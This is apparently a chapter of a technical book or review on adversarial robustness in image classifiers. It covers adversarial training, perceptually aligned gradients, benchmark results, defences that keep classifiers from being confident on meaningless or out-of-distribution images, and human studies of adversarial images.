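Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that do best against the worst allowed change to each image:

min over θ of Σ_(x,y) max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y).

Here f_θ is the classifier, L is the loss and δ is the change to the image x. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) explains that the usual approach alternates between using PGD to search for a δ that raises the loss while the weights are fixed, and updating the weights while δ is fixed.

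The four-pixel classifier illustrates one round of this training. Suppose the correct label for the original image is "absent". The sign step changed that image to (0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3), which raised the probability of "present" to 55%. Training keeps the altered image fixed and changes the weights, which start at (1, −2, 3, −1). The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is 0.55 times the pixel values, or (0.385, 0.220, 0.110, 0.165). Subtracting it gives new weights of (0.615, −2.220, 2.890, −1.165), which lower the altered image's logit to −0.23, so the classifier now labels it correctly. Because the weights have kept their signs, no other change within the budget raises the logit further, so none can make the classifier mislabel this image.

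In a deep network, the worst change to an image depends on the current weights, so every update needs fresh adversarial examples. An attack with seven steps requires seven gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eight times as much computation.

### The first results on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training in 2013. A small MNIST network reached a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone, but finding each example was slow, which limited how much they could try. The single sign step made the method practical. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the ordinary loss and the loss after a sign step of 0.25.

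Error on sign-step examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the new network's average confidence on its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random changes of the same size barely helped. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel left the error rate at 86.2%, and uniform noise within that range left it at 90.4%. Random changes hardly move the logits, so the network learns little from them.

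The 17.9% error rate is probably too favourable. Examples made against the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the new one, slightly more than examples made against the new network itself. An attacker who can use a network's own gradient should do at least as well as one who uses examples made against another network, so the single step was evidently not finding the worst changes.

Adversarial training also reduced a large network's test error on ordinary digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.782% over five runs. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the first-layer weights had become more localised and easier to interpret, an early sign of what later researchers found in the input gradient.

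### Drawing objects with a robust classifier

Gradient ascent on an ordinary network usually makes a photograph grainy. On a robust classifier, the same procedure adds features that people associate with the target class. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used this to produce images without a generator or any penalty on the pixels.

Their classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against seven-step PGD, with changes limited to a Euclidean norm of 3. To draw a class, they sampled a blurry starting image from a Gaussian distribution with the same average and covariance as the photographs of that class. They then took 60 gradient steps to lower the loss for the class, staying within a distance of 40 from the starting image. They showed randomly selected results, many of which are easy to recognise.

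If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 40 corresponds to an average change of about 0.1 per colour value, 13 times the size of the changes used in training. The gradient therefore stays meaningful well beyond the range that training directly covers.

The procedure still involves some image regularisation. The limit of 40 constrains the image, and the starting image already has the typical colours and rough layout of the class, so the image for a green snake starts out with green in it. In another experiment, on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the researchers started from photographs of other classes and allowed a distance of 300. Two valid images of the size used can be at most 388 apart, so this limit hardly restricts the search. The results still resembled the target classes.

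Santurkar and colleagues measured image quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a standard classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. They compared their images with those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time.

| Inception Score | Real training images | BigGAN | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 259.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 7.5 |

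The robust classifier has a higher Inception Score than BigGAN on ImageNet, but its FID is much worse, at 36.0 compared with 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer, so another classifier is likely to be confident about them too, which raises the Inception Score. FID is the fairer measure here, and by that measure the images are far less realistic than BigGAN's.

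The classifier used to draw these pictures got only 45% of ImageNet photographs right, so a classifier can produce recognisable drawings without classifying well. The drawings also depend on what the network has to learn for its task. When the researchers trained a classifier only on horses and zebras, with a max-norm budget, it seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and turning a zebra into a horse didn't work as expected.

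In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that randomised smoothing, like adversarial training, can produce gradients that are meaningful to people, usually called "perceptually aligned" gradients. Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of an image.

### Why the gradients become recognisable

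Santurkar and colleagues suggest that robust training acts as a prior inside the classifier. It stops the network from relying on features that an imperceptible change can alter, so its prediction changes only when something visible changes. This fits the account of non-robust features but doesn't explain why the visible changes look like parts of real objects rather than, say, strong stripes.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, roughly a thin curved surface called the data manifold. A small change along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, while a change off the surface adds something photographs don't contain. They argue that robust classifiers become insensitive mainly to changes off the surface, a property they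 call off-manifold robustness.

They define it by the ratio

E( f(x + u_off) − f(x) )² / E( f(x + u) − f(x) )²,

where u is random noise and u_off is the part of it that leaves the surface. For very small Gaussian noise, the output changes by g·u, where g is the input gradient, and the average square of this is proportional to ‖g‖². The numerator is likewise proportional to the squared length of the part of g that leaves the surface. The ratio is therefore the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. If it is near zero, following the gradient changes a photograph only in ways that photographs vary.

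Suppose all realistic four-pixel images have the form (z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂), like those of the generator in the previous section. The gradient (1, −2, 3, −1) has a squared length of 15. Averaging it within each pair gives its component along the surface formed by these images, (−0.5, −0.5, 1, 1), which has a squared length of 2.5. The other 83% of the gradient's squared length comes from the component perpendicular to the surface.

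If the weights are (−0.5, −0.5, 1, 1) instead, every realistic image gets the same logit as before, −z₁ + 2z₂, so accuracy on realistic images doesn't change. A sign step of 0.1 now moves the logit by 0.3 rather than 0.7. Gradient ascent from mid-grey ends at (0, 0, 1, 1), which is a realistic image, whereas with the old weights it ended at (1, 0, 1, 0), which isn't.

Robust training removes more sensitivity off the surface than along it, even though it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of direction. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. Sensitivity off the surface doesn't help with this, so training can remove it without reducing accuracy. Weight decay has the same effect in a linear classifier, where the input gradient is the weight vector. In a deep network, the gradient depends on many layers of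 weights together, so weight decay controls it only indirectly, and a penalty on the input gradient is the closer equivalent.

They also prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies along directions that carry information about the class. If backgrounds are unrelated to the labels, for example, the gradient is zero there. With many varied classes, though, the background often carries information about the label, so even an ideal gradient would highlight most of the picture.

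To test the explanation, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three robust training methods at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder and compared each network's gradient with the direction that makes the image more probable under a diffusion model. As training became stronger, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same and the gradients began to resemble the diffusion model's. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less recognisable again.

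The pattern was consistent across the methods, which supports the explanation. However, the measure of resemblance is indirect, because it compares AlexNet's activations for the two gradients instead of using human judgements. Srinivas and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must produce off-manifold robustness.

### Whether recognisable gradients imply robustness

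The link could run in the other direction too. Ganz and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to have recognisable gradients without ever showing them an adversarial example. They added a term to the ordinary loss:

λ Σ_c [ 1 − cos( ∂S_c/∂x, g_c(x) ) ].

The cosine between the gradient of class c's logit and a target gradient g_c(x) is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The best targets came from diffusion models. Rearranging the formula behind classifier guidance gives the target ∇log p(c|x) = ∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x). A much cruder target was the average photograph of the class minus the current image.

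The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Euclidean norm 0.5 | Max norm 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Class-average gradients | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Diffusion-model gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, max norm | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

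Aligning the gradients made the network more robust, and increasing λ made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the attack's Euclidean budget to 1, the network trained on diffusion-model gradients kept 30.43% accuracy, more than either adversarially trained network. But the gradients' appearance may not be the cause of this robustness. Pushing the gradient towards the data manifold removes its off-manifold part, which should help whether or not a person can recognise the result.

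Recognisable gradients also give little guarantee that a network will resist any particular attack. The network trained against Euclidean changes is of a type known for such gradients, yet it classified fewer than one in five images correctly with a max-norm budget of 8/255, and only 0.50% at 16/255. Conversely, the very strongly trained networks of Srinivas and colleagues were insensitive to changes but had lost their recognisable gradients.

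Wang and colleagues measured how closely recognisable gradients go with resistance to attack across 38 classifiers and image-text systems. They computed one input gradient per photograph and scored how well its edges matched those of the photograph. With ten unlabelled photographs per model, this score ranked pairs of models in the same order as attacks did 83.72% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. For systems that answer questions in words, the figure was 73.05%. Agreement fell substantially when they shuffled the gradient's values between locations, so its layout carries much of the information. The score is useful for quick, approximate comparisons, but it measures whether a gradient follows outlines already in a photograph, which is less demanding than drawing a new object.

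### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table combines figures from Bunzel's 2026 analysis of the leaderboard's entries with figures for the two most robust ImageNet models tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). All the budgets are max-norm.

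| Classifier | Photographs and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Average of 98 robust models | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Average of 30 robust models | ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L figures come from a sample of 1,000 photographs, so each has a margin of error of about 3 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it used an earlier version of the leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's analysis all date from 2024 or earlier, so the record there doesn't come from the latest work.

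The computation behind these results is hard to estimate. RobustBench records each model's accuracy, architecture and use of extra data, but Bunzel mentions no record of how much computation training took. The two ImageNet models have almost 200 million weights each and trained for 300 passes through the data. Each update used three PGD steps, so it needed about four gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

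Even these classifiers remain easy to fool by everyday standards. An invisible or barely visible change makes the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify about a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise get right, and Swin-L does slightly worse even when the allowed change is half as large. Robust classifiers are also still less accurate on unaltered photographs. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 5.85 points less than the best ordinary classifier, and the ten most robust ImageNet models average 13.06 points less. Part of that gap comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel compared all 30 ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same or similar designs, the robust models averaged 8.52 points less.

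Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers also label images as people do. They searched BigGAN's inputs for images that two robust classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". They made 1,008 such images with four robust classifiers, and 60 people chose between the two labels. Each classifier's labels matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, although the majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

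The four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers behind each image always disagree and people must side with one of them. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the rest, but none did. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Among these models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

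According to Reznik and colleagues, the mismatch arises because adversarial training constrains a classifier only within small distances of photographs. Farther away, the training objective does not directly determine where one class should end and another begin. Following a robust classifier's gradient can therefore produce a recognisable lion from many starting points, even though the classifier still assigns a high probability of "lion" to other images that people call a race car.

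## Making a classifier withhold confidence from meaningless images

Robust training protects a classifier against small changes to photographs, but softmax still divides all the confidence among the known classes when a picture shows none of them. The obvious remedy is to add a class for such pictures.

### An extra class for fooling images

Goodfellow and colleagues describe the traditional version as an extra output with a constant logit. Suppose the constant is 0. The three-class image with logits of 2, 1 and 0 then has a confidence of 61.0% instead of 66.5%. The image with logits of −8, −9 and −10 also had a confidence of 66.5%, but now the extra class gets 99.95% of the probability. This works for images that offer little evidence for any class. But a search can still raise the target's logit to 10, well above the constant, so the extra logit has to rise on fooling images too, and the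 network has to learn that from examples.

Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against a network trained on MNIST, added them to the training set as an eleventh class and trained a new network. They repeated this with each new network, keeping the earlier images in the training set, until they had trained 15 networks. The first batch had 6,000 images, about as many as each digit had, and every later batch had 1,000. By the end, the evolved images made up about a quarter of the training set.

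The new networks learned to recognise the old fooling images and stayed about as accurate on ordinary digits, but evolution kept producing new images that fooled them. The median confidence in these images dipped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

ImageNet gave a better result. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and trained one new network. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, with no loss of accuracy on photographs. (Without the extra weight on fooling images, retraining didn't prevent fooling.)

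However, the new network seems to have learned to recognise the style of CPPN images, including those that show an object, rather than meaninglessness in general. When the researchers gave it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it labelled 45 of them as CPPN images. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. If so, static made by gradient ascent might still fool the network. A longer search might also find images that fool it, as happened with AlexNet, which at first seemed to resist evolved static.

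Combining networks helped less. The earlier search against three networks at once still found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for nearly a quarter of the ImageNet classes. An average of 90% across three networks requires at least 70% from each, so none of them gave these images low confidence.

### Training for low confidence on noise

An alternative to adding a class is to train the network to spread its confidence evenly over the existing classes when the input is an outlier, meaning an image from outside the set it has to classify. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network that made no errors on Gaussian noise, without losing accuracy on ordinary images. One step along the sign of the gradient, starting from such noise, could still fool it.

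Hein and colleagues later compared training on noise with training on optimised noise. Half the images in each batch were ordinary training images. The other half were noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. For a training image x with label y and a noise image z, the loss was

−log P_y(x) + λ max_k log P_k(z).

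The second term is the log of the network's confidence on the noise image. With ten classes, this term is lowest when every class gets 10%. In the stronger version, PGD first changes each pixel value of z by up to 0.3 to make the confidence as high as possible, and training then lowers the confidence on the changed image. The table shows the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on optimised noise |
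|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Blurred noise after PGD | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs after PGD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

After training on noise, the classifier's confidence on noise images is 10.0%, the minimum for ten classes, but PGD can raise it to 98.5%. Training on optimised noise prevents this increase, even though the test attack took 200 steps and the training attack only 40. Both methods preserved accuracy on CIFAR-10.

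One likely reason this succeeded where Nguyen and colleagues' retraining on MNIST failed is that Hein and colleagues made new images against the current weights at every update, whereas each of Nguyen and colleagues' new networks trained on a fixed set of images made against its predecessors. Hein and colleagues' test was also easier to pass, because PGD had to stay within 0.3 of a noise image, while the evolutionary search used by Nguyen and colleagues had no such limit.

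The protection doesn't extend to all unfamiliar images. Confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other classes in much the same style, didn't fall at all. Scaled-up, clipped noise fooled the ordinary networks almost every time. The SVHN network trained on optimised noise was still more than 95% confident on 50.2% of these noise images, compared with only 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network.

### Low confidence away from the data

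A network of radial basis functions (RBFs) has low confidence far from its stored points by design. The logit of class k is

S_k(x) = Σ_l a_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the x_l are the stored points, the a_kl are weights and γ controls how fast a point's influence fades. Take ten classes and a single stored point, with γ = 1, a weight of 6 for one class and 0 for the others. At the stored point, the confidence is 97.8%. It falls to 50.3% at a distance of 1 and 11.0% at a distance of 2, and by 3 it is practically 10%, an even spread. The logits all shrink towards zero, whereas in a ReLU network they usually keep growing apart.

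Hein and colleagues prove this for any such network with K classes. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest stored point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) log( A / log(1 + Kε) ),

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. In the example, A is 6, and for an ε of one percentage point the formula gives a distance of 2.04.

Goodfellow and colleagues' shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits after a sign step of 0.25, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Softmax can't put the top of ten classes below 10%, so the network must have had a separate yes-or-no output for each digit. The attack was designed to raise the loss, not to find the most confident mistake, so a search for high confidence might well have exceeded 1.2%, but it would have had to move the image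 towards one of the network's stored points. If that point is a training image, the search ends at a recognisable digit.

RBF units also respond weakly to images that vary in ordinary ways, such as a digit shifted sideways, so they generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep versions, but every model whose units were inhibited enough to resist attacks had a high training error. This may be because a unit that barely responds to most images also passes back almost no gradient to learn from.

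### Guaranteed low confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, kept the deep ReLU network for choosing the class and used Gaussian functions only to decide how much to trust it. They estimate two densities. One, p(x|in), describes how likely an image is among the training images, and the other, p(x|out), how likely it is in a broad collection of other images. The corrected probability of class y is

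[ P_y p(x|in) + (1/M) p(x|out) ] / [ p(x|in) + p(x|out) ],

where P_y is the network's softmax probability and M is the number of classes.

Suppose there are ten classes and the network is 99.99% confident. If the image is 100 times more likely under p(x|in), the corrected confidence is 99.1%. If it is 100 times more likely under p(x|out), the corrected confidence is 10.9%. The correction pulls all the probabilities towards 10% but doesn't change their order, so the classifier predicts the same class.

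Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussian functions, and training keeps the functions for other images at least twice as wide as those for the training images. Far from the data, the narrower functions fade much faster, so the ratio p(x|in)/p(x|out) goes to zero and the method's confidence approaches 1/M. This holds even if the network's own confidence is 100%, so the theorem about ReLU networks far from the data does not limit the method.

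A similar calculation covers every image within a distance R of a given one. The upper limit on the ratio comes from treating the image as R closer to every centre of p(x|in) and R further from every centre of p(x|out). No image in that region can have a higher ratio, so no attack within it can raise the confidence above the value calculated from this limit.

To test other methods, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest region around each where their own method guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1/M for M classes, or 11% for ten. They ran PGD inside each region with 500 steps and 50 random restarts. The table gives the AUROC of each CIFAR-10 classifier, the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random outlier. Guessing gives 50%, and 0% means every outlier scores higher than every familiar image. Outlier exposure is much like training on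 noise, but uses a large collection of photographs as outliers.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | Noise after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% | 87.3% | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Average of five networks | 90.3% | 88.2% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Training on optimised outliers | 93.7% | 86.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Density-based confidence | 98.2% | 94.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

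Outlier exposure has the best results on natural outliers but fails against optimised noise. On each of the study's five datasets, the attack succeeded for all 200 noise images, meaning that the classifier was more confident on them than its median for familiar images. With training on optimised outliers, at most 3.5% of attacks succeeded on any dataset, though this method offers no guarantee.

The comparison favours the density method, because Meinke and Hein ran the attacks only in regions where that method can't fail. The guarantee doesn't help with adversarial examples, which lie so close to real photographs that p(x|in) may be high for them. When it is high, the correction barely changes the network's mistaken confidence. The tests also don't cover the smooth patterns that CPPNs generate, which may lie far from any certified region around noise.

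### Energy and generative classifiers

A joint energy-based model gets p(x) from the classifier's own logits. It treats exp(S_y(x)) as proportional to p(x, y). Dividing by the sum over the classes gives softmax as usual, but now the sum has a meaning as well:

log p(x) = log Σ_k exp(S_k(x)) − constant.

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a log-sum of 2.41, and logits of −8, −9 and −10 give −7.59. Softmax gives both images the same probabilities, so only the log-sum distinguishes them. Ordinary training doesn't set the overall level of the logits, so a joint model also needs training that raises the log-sum on real photographs relative to other images. This may not stop fooling images, because a search that raises the target's logit also raises the log-sum. Unless training had already lowered the log-sum along the search's path, the image would score as more like a real photograph as the model became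 more confident in the wrong class.

A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how likely each image is within each class, and applies Bayes' rule to get a label. Bayes' rule can still make the classifier nearly certain about a meaningless image, as it did with static in the earlier example of jaguars and leopards. To avoid this, the classifier also has to check p(x) and reject the image when p(x) is too low.

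Nguyen and colleagues suggested using a generative model to withhold confidence from images unlike the training data, but they left the idea untested because the generative models of 2014 couldn't handle ImageNet. The failure of Goodfellow and colleagues' generative MNIST model under sign steps is discouraging. However, the optimised images in that test started from real digits rather than noise, so it measures errors near the data, not confidence in static. Meinke and Hein cite later findings that variational autoencoders, normalising flows and generative adversarial networks also give too high a likelihood to images far from their training data. They therefore settled for plain Gaussian functions, which describe photographs less well but fall predictably with distance from the data.

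### How detectors fare under attack

Much recent work leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, which computes a score from the classifier's outputs or internal activations and rejects images that score too low. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested several detectors on a CIFAR-10 network. They used 40 steps of PGD to change outlier images so that the detector would accept them. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over six sets of outliers, for three limits on how much each pixel value could change.

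| Detector score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.81% | 25.06% | 3.76% |
| Energy (the log-sum of the logits) | 55.20% | 22.85% | 3.24% |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 69.51% | 43.52% | 17.86% |
| The same distance, with ROSS | 81.02% | 74.58% | 58.81% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, softmax confidence is higher for an altered outlier than for a real CIFAR-10 photograph about 96% of the time. The energy score does no better, but it comes from an ordinary classifier, and a jointly trained model might behave differently.

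Stoica and colleagues propose a defence called ROSS, which adds random noise to 25 copies of the image, computes a score for each and takes the median. If the median is high enough, ROSS adds a bonus that grows as the 25 scores become more alike, because scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more. The improvement is large, but the result, 58.81%, is still not far above guessing. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, this detector accepted 82% of the altered outliers.

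Even these figures may be too favourable, because the attack optimised the plain score rather than the ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues ran a small test that attacked ROSS directly by averaging over its random noise, and found this attack weaker than the ordinary one by about 3 points of AUROC. They attribute this to noisy gradients. But an attacker who knows the whole defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the weaker result mainly shows that the direct attack needs more work. Noise also reduces performance on unaltered images. For another base score, raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the AUROC under attack at 8/255 from 18.94% to 54.32%, but lowered it from 91.15% to 84.72% with no attack.

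Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, combine three signals in the hope that an attack will disturb at least one. The first is the energy. The second is an estimate of how easily the prediction would change, calculated by dividing the top logit's lead over the next four by how fast that lead changes with the network's late features. For example, a lead of 4 that changes at a rate of 2 would vanish after the features move by about 2. The third is the agreement between predictions for the original image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped version.

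On four ImageNet networks, TriScore had a better average AUROC under attack than any of 15 existing detectors. It came first in 27 of the 40 combinations of attack and network. Gursoy and Mansard state that the attacks were non-adaptive, meaning they targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. The results therefore show that TriScore detects many ordinary adversarial examples, but an attacker who also optimised images against its three signals might evade it much more often.

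Changing the training seems to help more than adding a detector afterwards. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector without adversarial training had an AUROC of 93.1% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under a 1,000-step PGD attack. With adversarial training on outliers, the figures were 87.4% and 70.2%. But in one of the paper's harder tests, the trained detector's AUROC fell from 75.6% to 37.8%, which is worse than guessing.

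Making only the classifier's labels robust isn't enough to keep it from being confident about outliers. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with points on a plane, where two regions belong to known classes and two contain outliers. Adversarial training on the known classes protects the boundary between them, but an attacker can still push an outlier into the area where the classifier is confident. To prevent this, the training also has to include attacks on the outliers.

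### Testing whether the remedy works

A sensible test uses ordinary, familiar photographs that were not part of training to set the rejection threshold, for example so that 95% of them pass, and then keeps that threshold fixed. It should also record the classifier's accuracy, since a system can avoid being fooled by rejecting nearly everything.

The next test should use natural outliers, including some that closely resemble the familiar images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 photographs are a much harder test than house numbers. It also helps to test the exact network one plans to use. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 models and found that the results depend on the combination of detector and model, and that some advanced training recipes made detection worse.

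The next test is noise, including kinds that the training didn't use. The networks that Hein and colleagues trained on blurred noise scored perfectly on new blurred noise, but that is weak evidence of how they would handle other kinds. Uniform noise, shuffled pixels and high-contrast noise clipped to the valid range are easy to generate.

The last and hardest test uses images optimised against the whole system. If D(x) is the detector's score and τ is the threshold, an attacker wants an image that maximises

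log P_c(x) − κ max(0, τ − D(x)).

The penalty disappears as soon as the detector accepts the image, so the search then only has to raise confidence in class c. The constant κ sets how much weight the search gives to getting past the detector. If the defence adds random noise, the search should average its gradients over many samples. If the gradient is close to zero, as it can be far from an RBF network's stored points, a gradient-free search is a useful check on whether the attack failed only because it lacked a usable gradient.

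The search for fooling images should start from noise, blank images and natural outliers, with several restarts and more steps than training used. Some runs should have no limit on the distance from the start, because a fooling image doesn't have to be close to any particular image. CPPN patterns should be tested in a separate run, since a network that gives low confidence to static may still give high confidence to stripes.

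An image counts as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it, so averaging success rates over attacks can understate the failure rate. Three attacks that each succeed on a different 20% of the images have an average success rate of 20%, but together they succeed on 60%. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) rightly criticises other studies for using only one type of PGD attack, but its own main results average six conditions, one of which is no attack.

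Finally, someone has to look at the images that still received high confidence. If the unlimited search against a ladybird class produces a picture that people call a ladybird, the classifier was right to be confident.

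## Judging what a synthesised image shows about the classifier

Whether a confident prediction is wrong depends on what people see in the image, and their answers change with how they are asked. Even when everyone recognises the picture, it may provide little information about how the classifier handles photographs. Researchers have tested both points with human participants.

### Whether people see what the classifier names

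Nguyen and colleagues evolved some patterns that make sense once you know the label, such as those for "chain-link fence", "computer keyboard" and "bagel". They thought that nobody would name the class without being told.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this observation in eight experiments, most of them with 200 online participants. In the first, people saw 48 of the evolved patterns and guessed which of two labels a machine had given each one. The wrong label came from another image in the set. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. Later experiments used harder choices and other kinds of image. The table shows the share of participants who did better than chance, as reported by Zhou and Firestone, and the average agreement with the network, mostly from a later reanalysis.

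| Images | Choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, random wrong label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, network's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
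| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) present the reanalysis in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and object to the measure in the third column. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so a person with two matches counts as agreeing with the machine. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as agreeing. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the images.

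An average of 10% is still nearly five times chance, so people did see something in the images. But the agreement came mostly from a few images, such as the chain-link fence, which was easy because the picture shows a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or rough shape. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. For one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, they offered AlexNet's label "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could look like such a curve. People chose AlexNet's label 28.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 25%. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the average was 49.8%.

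The researchers chose the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, while random labels make it easy, so neither figure is the true rate. They also contrast people's answers with the network's confidence of over 99%, but the search had optimised the images to produce that confidence. The experiment does show that people who agree with the network often see only something orange and curved, which fits several classes.

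How an image was made also matters. Dujmović and colleagues used gradients to make new images of static that AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified confidently. Participants saw three at a time and tried to pick the one that matched a given class. They did no better than chance, on average or on any single image. Zhou and Firestone's participants had scored 29.0% on evolved static, but that test used only eight images. Zhou and Firestone noticed that many of these contain a small object near the centre.

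Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably didn't recognise most of the images in the ordinary sense. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog, whereas a classifier has to pick a label either way. I think this settles much of the dispute. "Bagel" may be the best available label for a golden ring, but a 99.99% probability that the picture shows a bagel is still wrong. All eight experiments forced participants to choose. A better test would first ask people what they see, accept "nothing" as an answer, and only then offer labels.

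Small changes to photographs leave less room for dispute. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) reports that such changes bias people slightly. In one forced-choice experiment, people gave the answer that the change favoured on 52% of trials. A neural network not used to create the changes did so 85.3% of the time.

### Whether synthetic images help people predict a network

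If a synthetic image explains what part of a network responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict how that part responds to photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on GoogLeNet, using images made with the regularised method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that activated one of the network's channels very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

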